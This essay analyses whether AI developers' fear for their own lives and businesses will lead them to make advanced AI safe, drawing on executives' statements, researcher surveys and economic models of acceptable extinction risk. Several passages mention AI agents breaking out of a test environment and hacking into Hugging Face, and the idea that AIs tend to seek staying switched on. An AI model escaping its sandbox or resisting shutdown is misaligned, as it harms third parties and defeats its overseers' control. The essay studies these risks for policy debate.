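# Whether AI developers who face danger from their own systems will make them safe enough

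## The argument that developers will protect themselves and so protect everyone

The self-protection argument is that companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will make their systems safe because unsafe ones would harm the builders too. It is part of a wider dispute over whether AI might escape human control and cause a disaster, possibly one that kills everybody, and what governments should do about that. People who accept the argument tend to worry less about such a disaster and see less need for new laws. Critics must explain why clever, well-informed engineers would build something that could kill them. "Developer" here means a company that builds advanced AI, including its executives and researchers, although their interests sometimes differ.

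### How supporters put it

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, gave a well-known short version of this argument at a press event in Paris in June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He said that machines would eventually outsmart people, but not for many years, and that experts could keep them safe. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports his central remark that an AI will still run in a data centre that people can shut down, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (Kahn, 2023) reports his companion claim that day that people are collectively "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems that nobody has tested in sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments where a program can do no outside harm.

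Yann LeCun had argued along these lines for years. Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require many "stupid engineering mistakes" at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. In an interview with Time, *Yann LeCun*, he made the point using airliners, which nobody would fill with passengers before testing.

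Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, gives a longer version of this argument in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He discusses the fear that an AI would pursue a badly chosen goal with no regard for the side effects. He thinks this scenario refutes itself because it would require people "so gifted" that they can design an all-powerful machine, "yet so idiotic" that they would put it in charge of everything before checking how it works. His advice about a machine that is malevolent and tamperproof is "Don't build one."

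Both men appeal to developers' competence, and neither says that developers will be careful because they fear for their lives. That fear is only implied, since handing the world to an untested machine is idiotic partly because the person who does it lives in the world. Pinker's historical evidence is that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers who used accident statistics to write regulations and improve designs. This is good evidence that societies learn from accidents, but weaker evidence about what builders would do out of fear alone, without the regulations and before the accidents.

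Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, revived the argument in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg said that every lab already had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace, and faced "significant liability" for harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He also expected users to reject agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) that did not follow their instructions (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). His example was Muse, a Meta model whose release the company had delayed for several months to work on safety and security. He wrote that the delay was "the right thing for people and for us", and Meta had not asked its rivals to wait as well.

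Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, came closest to repeating LeCun. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) describes an interview in which he told the journalist Ezra Klein, "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product." Earlier that month, Huang had told a software conference that the industry needed no new laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He argued there that safety was a matter for engineers and that market pressure would hold companies to account, a view that Zuckerberg endorsed, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Huang has a financial interest in the question, since AI companies buy his chips. In the same week, he urged an audience in Scotland to hold back products that were not ready and forecast that Nvidia's chip sales would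 double (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*). He also conceded to Klein that most AI labs put 80 percent of their effort into capability, whereas Nvidia puts about 80 percent into verification. He expects the labs' balance to flip, so his argument is partly a forecast.

### Who bears the danger, and how much safety is enough

A shared risk threatens both the developer and everyone else. A bus driver who sets out with bad brakes, for example, endangers themselves as well as their passengers. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described such a risk in 2023 when he said the bad case was "lights-out for all of us", a remark that Taylor also quotes.

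A third-party risk falls on people outside the company and largely spares the developer. A factory creates this kind of risk when it discharges waste into a river and its owner lives upstream. An AI example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Taken literally, the self-protection argument covers only shared risks, because a third-party risk exposes the developer only to legal and commercial consequences.

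Residual risk is the probability of disaster that remains after a developer has taken its safety measures. Since those measures rarely bring the probability to zero, even a developer that wants to be safe must decide, openly or not, how much residual risk to accept.

An AI system is safe enough if the people who bear the remaining risk would accept it, not just the developer. Suppose a contractor would drive over his own new bridge despite a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will collapse, because the contract will make him rich. Commuters get none of that money and would want better odds. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The contractor wants to stay alive, but his bridge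 is still a hundred times too dangerous by that standard. The self-protection argument therefore has to show that developers will take enough care, not just some care.

### Fear of dying and fear of lawsuits

Supporters also appeal to two motives. Bodily self-interest is the wish to protect oneself and one's family from death or injury. Commercial self-interest is the wish to avoid lawsuits, lost customers and regulation. LeCun's and Pinker's remarks are best read as appeals to ordinary prudence, with bodily danger implied. Zuckerberg and Huang talk mainly about liability and the market.

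Commercial self-interest works best on harms that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for, so it gives developers a reason to reduce many risks to third parties. If an agent deletes a customer's files, for example, the customer can leave or sue. But a company can lose no more than everything it owns, so a disaster that costs society a hundred times the company's value costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company no reason to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, because no one would be left to sue.

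Staff members' concern for their own physical safety covers roughly the opposite range of dangers. It is strongest for a catastrophe that would kill the developer's own staff, and it does not protect strangers from dangers that the staff do not face.

Evidence of how developers respond to commercial risk therefore can't show how they would respond to danger to their own lives. If Zuckerberg's account is right, the Muse delay is evidence that a large company will give up several months to avoid releasing a flawed product. But the delay would have made commercial sense even to someone who thought AI could never kill anybody. Evidence against the argument has the same limitation. A company that treats lawsuits as a cost of doing business has shown that it will gamble with money, but this is weak evidence that its executives would gamble with their children's lives.

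### The five premises

For the fear of a dangerous system to produce adequate safety, five things have to be true:

1. Belief: developers see the danger.
2. Preference: they mind it more than they want the prize, meaning the money, power, reputation or longer life that a working system would bring them.
3. Freedom: rivals do not force their hand.
4. Ability: they can make the system safe.
5. Scope: what protects them also protects the public.

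LeCun's sentence includes the belief premise in the words "if you realize", since developers won't fear a danger they don't recognise. This premise is awkward for the argument's supporters, who mostly think the danger is small. LeCun, who now chairs the company AMI Labs, told Axios in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that fears of extinction were wrong and "extremely destructive". Huang told Klein that it was irresponsible of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, to put the chance of societal destruction at 10 percent. One can consistently believe that a danger is remote and that developers would respond if it became real, but a developer who has long dismissed the warnings may be slow to notice when they come true.

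Developers may believe that their own systems endanger them and still accept the risk, just as some people smoke or climb mountains knowing the odds. Elon Musk founded an AI company after warning that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2025 he said that he expected a good outcome but had partly reconciled himself to a bad one, since "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him as part of its explanation for the AI race, but cautions that he does not represent every executive.

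Supporters of the argument and their critics disagree openly about whether developers are free to slow down. Klein asked Huang about a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI labs wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang answered that no one is pushing the labs to ship untested products. LeCun and Pinker don't address the question, because they write about what "we" or "humans" would do, as though there were a single decision to make, when several companies decide separately. Because rivals can go on building if one company declines, each company has a motive for preemption, which means deploying early so that a rival does not deploy first.

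Supporters expect testing and small failures to teach developers how to make their systems safe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, cite a 2019 conversation with the AI researcher Rohin Shah for the view that AI systems will probably have lesser failures before any that could end humanity, and that people will learn from them. They reply that nobody knows how a future system might fail, or how quickly. Even a careful engineer could also miss a fault that is less obvious than a car's missing brakes. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that a system that optimises some of the things people care about will often push the rest to extreme values.

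El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that LeCun said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had done what they were built to do, in environments that were not properly isolated, and that better safeguards could have prevented the trouble. If so, the incident supports the ability premise. But a leading developer also made the kind of mistake that LeCun had said in 2016 would take a great deal of stupidity to make.

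A developer that can't make a system safe can still decline to build it, as LeCun and Pinker recommend for the worst cases. The argument then depends more on its other premises, because adding a safety feature takes only some time and money, while a developer that declines to build gives up everything it hoped to gain from the system and may let a competitor gain it instead.

The scope premise, that whatever protects the developer also protects everyone else, is the easiest to overlook. A heavy car protects its occupants but is more dangerous to pedestrians. Similarly, a developer might protect its own staff and property from a system that remained dangerous to other people, and it would then have no self-interested reason to do more.

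### Whose fear and whose decision

LeCun uses "you" for both the person who realises that the system is unsafe and the person who does not build it. Inside a company, these may be different people with different things to gain and lose.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* imagines an OpenAI researcher who believes that the work could end in catastrophe. If she resigned, OpenAI would continue without her, and if OpenAI closed, Google would continue. If she stayed, she would earn a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps some fame. A disaster would kill her along with everyone else, but her choice barely changes its probability. If resigning lowered the chance of disaster by one in a million, and she would pay $10 million to escape certain death, resigning would be worth $10 to her on purely selfish grounds. The paper offers this as only a partial explanation and puts more weight on optimism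 and on a culture that has grown used to extreme risks.

Executives can postpone a release or cancel a project, so their choices matter far more than most people's. They also stand to gain much more money and reputation if the system works. A shared disaster would kill them like anyone else, but they may weigh that risk against a reward that no member of the public has been promised.

An investor's financial loss is limited to the money she put in, and if she holds shares in several rival developers, she may not care much which of them wins. She too would die in a catastrophe, but she is usually far removed from the technical evidence that might alarm her. The company can go bankrupt or have to pay damages, but it cannot be physically harmed, so claims that a developer "would be destroying itself" need to be separated into claims about the firm's finances and claims about people's lives.

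The gap between the people who decide and the people who are harmed is even wider for third-party risks. The executive who approves a release may be in little physical danger from it, while the people whose hospital or bank the system disrupts had no say in the decision. Huang told Klein that companies shipping unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. Liability narrows the gap only if it reaches the person who decides. A criminal charge against an executive would give that person a reason for caution that a fine, which falls on the company and its shareholders, does not.

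## Whether developers believe their systems endanger them

Developers disagree in public about whether AI could cause a disaster that would kill them. Some AI company leaders put the chance at 10 percent or more, while others see almost no danger. The self-protection argument applies only to developers who take the danger seriously and think their own systems could cause it, not just a rival's.

### What leaders and staff have said

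Dario Amodei told an interviewer that the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be between 10 and 25 percent. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gave a wider range for the chance that humans go extinct within a year of AI reaching roughly human level: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Yudkowsky and Soares quote both men, without dates, in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the catastrophe Amodei described might leave survivors and Legg's range applies only if somebody builds AI of that kind. Legg's range is also so wide that it mainly shows how unsure he was.

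Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In May 2023, many leading figures in AI signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but does not commit signers to any estimate of its probability.

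At the other extreme, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives Yann LeCun's estimate of existential risk from AI as effectively zero. LeCun is now a developer himself, and if he is wrong, his wish to stay alive won't make him careful.

Some employees have recently been blunter than their chief executives. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning its systems with human values, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said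 he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put it at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say. The Czech technology site SMARTmania notes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí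 bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that members of safety teams are also over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders hold alarming views, but not how common those views are.

These estimates also concern AI in general. A developer who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent might attribute nine-tenths of that risk to careless rivals, which leaves 2 percent for their own company's systems. The self-protection argument holds only if this smaller risk is large enough to change what the company does, and developers rarely state it publicly.

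### What surveys of researchers have found

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. For the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the team emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, all for people who had published at six such venues the year before. About 10 percent replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers.

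The main question in this series is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer in the fourth round was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. A year earlier the median had been 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in the middle of the group could move the median from 5 to 10.

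In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 round said its questions presupposed the danger. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions came from what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. He doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey never specified how AI would drive humans extinct. Grace replied that it matters whether researchers consider the risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

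Grace and her colleagues have a better answer to the complaint about wording than to the complaint about who replies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes produced similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the other. On participation, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is some reassurance, but a survey team can see a researcher's career or country and not their private worry, so worried people could still have been more willing to answer.

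Who responds to a survey can greatly change the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a slightly altered version of the same question before a discussion of the subject. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 2023 figure. The difference is probably partly due to who chose to attend.

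Field's survey also covered the reasons behind such probabilities. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and the 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 35 percent agreed with LeCun that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

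Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety research. About 63 percent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. He concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. Ignorance may well make people complacent, but people who think the subject is silly are also unlikely to read about it, and the survey can't separate these two explanations.

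Researchers looked far less worried in a much larger survey. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Nine percent thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in an earlier poll.

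These results don't contradict those of AI Impacts, because a person can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about more ordinary problems. But they matter for the self-protection argument, because what people worry about most probably predicts how they spend their working time better than the probability of extinction they give in a survey.

All three surveys also have trouble reaching the people who build the most advanced systems. Some 77 percent of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Only about 18 of Field's respondents worked in industry, and some of them may have worked at companies that don't build such systems. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample under-represents researchers at the companies that do, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws names. The surveys show that fear of AI extends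 well beyond a few activists, but they don't show what the typical developer believes, let alone the typical chief executive.

### Whether stated belief guides action

An executive who says there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe may mean it as a forecast or may just be used to saying it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many leaders of AI companies don't believe their own warnings the way they believe they should look before crossing a road.

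Part of their explanation is optimism. They compare an AI executive with a contractor on his first bridge who dismisses the engineers' specific objections and puts the chance of any obstacle at 20 percent at worst. They think people choose a number like this when they can't deny a risk and don't want to frighten anyone. Founders are also unusually hopeful, since hopefulness is part of what makes someone start a company. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because anyone can check a contractor's promise against builders' record of frequent schedule overruns, and no such record exists for superhuman AI. LeCun would say 20 percent is far too high, and past projects can't show who is right.

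Another part is habituation. People in the field casually trade estimates of "p(doom)", their personal guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe as serious as extinction, and these estimates are often 10 percent or higher. A new employee who hears a colleague say "20 percent" over lunch, and then sees that colleague go back to work, learns that the number calls for no response. After a few years it may sound ordinary. Habituation is especially damaging to the self-protection argument because developers keep stating the belief but feel less of the fear that was supposed to follow from it.

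Yudkowsky and Soares's most speculative suggestion is that some leaders never felt the belief they professed. They distinguish between what people say in public, what they tell themselves in private and what they actually expect to happen to them. Before co-founding OpenAI, Altman joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares hear no grief, horror or urge to prevent the disaster in that remark. They note that around 2015, an executive who talked about the end of the world could attract attention, as well as tens of millions of dollars from funders who perhaps believed it more sincerely.

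Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a guess, and tone is poor evidence of belief, since surgeons talk calmly about operations that may kill the patient. Coxon describes the opposite pattern in the thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), where he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, while he hears "the same people express fear" in private. The two accounts could both be accurate, because Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly describing founders in 2015, before ChatGPT existed, and Coxon is describing colleagues in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company.

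Formal documents also aren't conclusive evidence of what developers believe. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit reports in *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* that Anthropic plans to warn potential investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. But a company about to sell shares has a legal motive to mention even remote dangers, because investors can sue over the ones it leaves out.

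Yudkowsky and Soares also note that in 2015 some people already thought aligning a superintelligence might be as hard as launching a rocket, and that none of them founded OpenAI. Suppose ten equally able people consider starting an AI company, and their estimates of the danger range from 1 percent to 90 percent. The most frightened will probably decline, so whoever goes ahead is likely to have one of the lower estimates, even if all ten are honest and their average estimate is about right. The same sorting continues among the staff, because employees who resign out of fear leave calmer colleagues behind. This process tends to put less fearful people in charge, which weakens the self-protection argument's assumption that fear will motivate them to make their systems safe.

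### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by how much one likes the conclusion. An engineer who hopes that a model is safe may accept a reassuring test result at once, but rerun a worrying test until he finds a flaw in it. He tells no lies, and each rerun looks like ordinary diligence, but he ends up more confident in the model's safety than the evidence justifies.

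Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, list this among the reasons why companies race to build powerful AI agents without enough regard for the danger. They draw on work by the psychologist Ziva Kunda to argue that people wear "blinders" in order to see themselves as good. Money is one motive for doing so, but a developer may also want power, or want to feel that a life's work is "the right thing to do." Confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already thinks, then protects the comfortable conclusion. (They also mention people who would be glad to see AI replace humanity. Those people may see the danger clearly and simply not mind it.)

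If this account is right, danger to a developer's own life could even make her more likely to dismiss the risk. The thought that her work might kill a stranger is uncomfortable, and the thought that it might also kill her children is much more so. She can relieve that discomfort by changing her work, which would mean giving up her career, or by deciding that the risk is small.

Bengio and colleagues say that motivated reasoning may be involved, but they don't measure it. Two surveys offer slight evidence of it. In Field's survey, average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.57 out of 5 among industry respondents, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. These results could mean that salaries shape beliefs, or that people in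 industry know more about how ordinary and limited many AI products are. Field's sample also includes very few industry respondents.

Self-interest can also push people towards alarm. Safety researchers have jobs because of the danger, and critics of AI Impacts have pointed to its funding from organisations that campaign on AI risk. In her interview with Palisade, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind sensibly invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Motivated reasoning is a reason to discount what interested parties say, but by itself it can't show which side is wrong about the size of the risk.

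### Staying because of the danger

A developer can believe in the danger, feel it, and still have a good reason to keep working. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risks. The researcher in the earlier example could lower the chance of disaster by one in a million by resigning. If her research lowers it by the same amount instead, she protects herself by staying. To an observer, she would then look the same as a colleague who doesn't care about the danger.

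The reasoning is sound, but it applies much better to a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in models the company would build anyway than to someone who makes the models more capable, as Coxon did before he resigned. Jeffrey Ladish, another of Palisade's interviewees, left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, so people with similar fears have drawn opposite conclusions about where to work.

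Senior staff can make the same case for the whole company. Yeni Akit reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, says top people at the labs see themselves as the good side and think things would turn out worse if they stopped. They may be right if their rivals are more reckless. But the belief would also be convenient, because it turns a profitable and prestigious job into a public duty. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a given company had stayed out of the race, so the belief is hard to test, which leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning.

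Someone who stays because of the danger should be able to say in advance what danger, or what failure of their own work, would make them leave. A person who can describe neither probably has other reasons for staying. Nanda has named a condition for staying, although outsiders would struggle to tell whether his work still meets it.

Even when sincere, this reply partly supports the self-protection argument and partly weakens it. It defends the character of people who work on dangerous systems, but it also means that a developer can be thoroughly afraid of AI and conclude that the way to stay alive is to keep building it.

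### Builders who exposed themselves to a danger they denied

Several people in history have risked their lives on an opinion and been wrong, so the public may not be protected just because developers who see no danger are risking their own lives too.

Thomas Midgley Jr., the American engineer who developed leaded petrol, insisted that its lead was safe and gave himself lead poisoning. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued that the link between cigarettes and lung cancer might not be causal, since some gene could make people both enjoy tobacco and develop the disease. Defenders of tobacco used his findings before the US Congress in the 1960s. Fisher smoked, so he took the risk that he told others not to worry about. He died of colon cancer, which *Making Sense of the Death Race* says is 39 percent more common in long-term smokers than in non-smokers. If smoking causes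 that whole difference, it accounts for about 28 percent of long-term smokers' cases, so his cancer probably had another cause.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose these examples because they ended badly, and nobody has counted the engineers who noticed a similar danger in time and stopped. We therefore can't infer from these cases how often people deceive themselves when their own work endangers them, but the cases show that intelligence, expertise and a personal stake don't always prevent such self-deception.

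Midgley's exposure to lead is good evidence that he believed his own claims that it was safe, since someone who was lying would have avoided it, but it is no evidence that the claims were true. Similarly, if a developer's children will live in the world that his AI transforms, the public can be more confident that his reassurances are honest, but he may still be mistaken.

A personal stake can't correct a sincere mistake about risk. A self-interested person will pay for a safety measure if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability he assigns to that harm. Suppose a $100,000 precaution would remove a 10 percent chance of a disaster that a developer would pay $10 million to avoid. The precaution is worth $1 million to him, so he should buy it. But if he sincerely thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000, he values the precaution at only $1,000 and declines. If the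 disaster also threatened his family, he might pay $100 million to avoid it, yet the precaution would still seem to be worth only $10,000. He has underestimated the probability by a factor of a thousand, and few increases in what he stands to lose are large enough to make up for that.

A personal stake could help indirectly by giving developers more reason to check their beliefs about the danger, since they might die if they are mistaken. But checking seems worthwhile only to someone who has some doubt. To a developer who is sure that the danger is imaginary, as LeCun appears to be, a thorough investigation looks like a waste of money that could be spent on improving the product.

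Harm sometimes corrects the mistaken belief that a technology is safe, but only if it comes quickly, has an obvious cause and leaves somebody to learn from it. Lead and tobacco smoke injure people over years, so Midgley and Fisher could feel well on any given day and take that as confirmation that they were safe. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. His apprentice went on to develop better safety precautions, but nobody would survive an extinction-level AI accident to do the same.

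Smaller accidents could change a developer's mind before a fatal one happens. Beliefs in the field do seem to respond to events, since estimates of the danger rose between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. But people can interpret an accident to fit what they already believe, as Hubinger and LeCun could when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. In the months after the attack, Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill everyone, while LeCun blamed the attack on poor isolation of the test environment.

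## How much danger a self-interested developer would accept

A developer who believes her own system could kill her still has to weigh that danger against what she would gain if it worked. Her wish to stay alive limits the risk she will accept, but that limit rises with the potential gain, and it can disappear if she doesn't much mind the disaster.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a selfish executive must either launch a system now or give it up for good. Call the value of the rest of her life without the system V₀, and its value with a working system V₁. If the system fails she dies at once, and she counts that outcome as zero. When the chance of failure is p, launching is worth (1 − p) × V₁ to her on average. She gains by launching if this is more than V₀, which means that she accepts the risk if

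p < 1 − V₀/V₁

Suppose success would bring her enough money and fame to make the rest of her life 10 percent better. Then V₀/V₁ is 1/1.1, and she would accept a risk of up to about 9 percent. If she instead expects AI-designed medicine to raise her remaining years from 40 to 120, all equally good, V₀/V₁ is one third and she would accept a risk of up to about 67 percent. She wants to live in both cases, but even 9 percent is thousands of times the 1 in 100,000 risk that bridge engineers aim for.

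These limits are the most danger the developer would accept, and she would prefer less. At the limit, launching leaves her no better off than giving up, so she would still put effort into making the system safer first.

The rule also bears on whether developers believe their own warnings. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of dying at 25 percent, the top of Dario Amodei's range for a civilisational catastrophe, would be foolish to run that risk for a life 10 percent better, but not for a life three times as long. A developer who names an alarming number and keeps building may therefore be sincere, selfish and consistent.

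Giving disaster a value of zero treats it as no worse than her own death, but she may consider it much worse if her children would die too. If its value is D, her limit is (V₁ − V₀)/(V₁ − D). If disaster is as bad for her as her ordinary future is good (D = −V₀), her limit falls from 9 percent to about 5 percent for the 10 percent gain, and from 67 percent to 50 percent for the 80 extra years. Caring about her family makes her more careful, but not nearly careful enough if the possible gain is very large.

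### Why she might still wait

Few real choices are between now and never. The executive could spend another year on safety work, which would cut the risk from p to a lower figure, p′. But she might die of something else during that year, with probability m. Leaving aside whatever she enjoys while she waits, a year's delay pays if

(1 − m)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

The left side is her chance of surviving both the year and the launch, and the right side is her chance of surviving a launch today. If a launch today has a 10 percent chance of killing her and her yearly death rate is 0.4 percent, typical of middle age, she should wait if the year's work cuts the launch risk by more than 0.36 percentage points. If her yearly death rate is 2 percent, more typical of the late sixties, the work must cut the risk by more than 1.84 points.

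This difference grows over time. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which is one percentage point in the first year. The older woman launches immediately, because one point is too small a reduction to justify waiting. She would launch any system with a risk below about 17 percent. The younger woman waits about nine years, until the risk is just under 4 percent and another year of work would remove less risk than she would face from ordinary causes while waiting. The two are equally selfish and well informed, but the older woman would accept more than four times as much risk.

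Serious illness has an even stronger effect. Someone with more than a 10 percent chance of dying within the year should not wait even if the delay would remove the whole 10 percent risk. Most heads of the leading AI companies are in their forties or fifties and can afford excellent medical care, which gives them a good selfish reason to be patient. But a board or a government may include much older people.

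Waiting a year to launch is more attractive if the executive also counts the value of living through that year. If a working system would give her 1,400 more years, the extra year lowers the cut in risk needed to justify waiting by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the system would give her 120 years whenever she launched it, the extra year lowers the required cut by about 0.8 points. The younger woman would then wait even if the risk weren't falling at all. All of this also assumes that no rival launches in the meantime.

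### When the prize is wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies how much risk of extinction is worth running for faster economic growth. He imagines a planner who maximises everyone's expected welfare. In his simplest model, everyone gains equally from AI and everyone dies together, so population size cancels out and the planner would accept the same risk as a typical person who cares only about herself.

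In this model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year that people use it, but each year also carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. He first assumes logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Under this assumption, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.

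This result is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, it is best never to switch the AI on. Jones calls both figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

His results depend even more on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). Logarithmic utility corresponds to a γ of 1, and at higher values each extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty. When γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk has reached 4 percent.

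Jones then considers a single gamble, in which people adopt AI once and either survive or die immediately. His limit on acceptable risk has the same form as the break-even rule. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for four versions of success.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
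|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because a person can enjoy only so much of it. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. Jones explains that longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units" because both change how long people can expect to live. The benefit of a longer life also isn't capped the way the benefit of more consumption is.

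Jones gives the self-protection argument some support. He notes that rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher living standards, and AI executives are very rich. His formula implies that, with a γ of 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average would accept a risk of only about 0.5 percent for 10 percent growth, compared with 4.9 percent for the average person. But if AI also halves her death rate, her limit rises to about 25 percent. A billionaire should therefore be very careful with her life if she wants more money, but might accept almost as much danger as anybody else if she wants a longer life.

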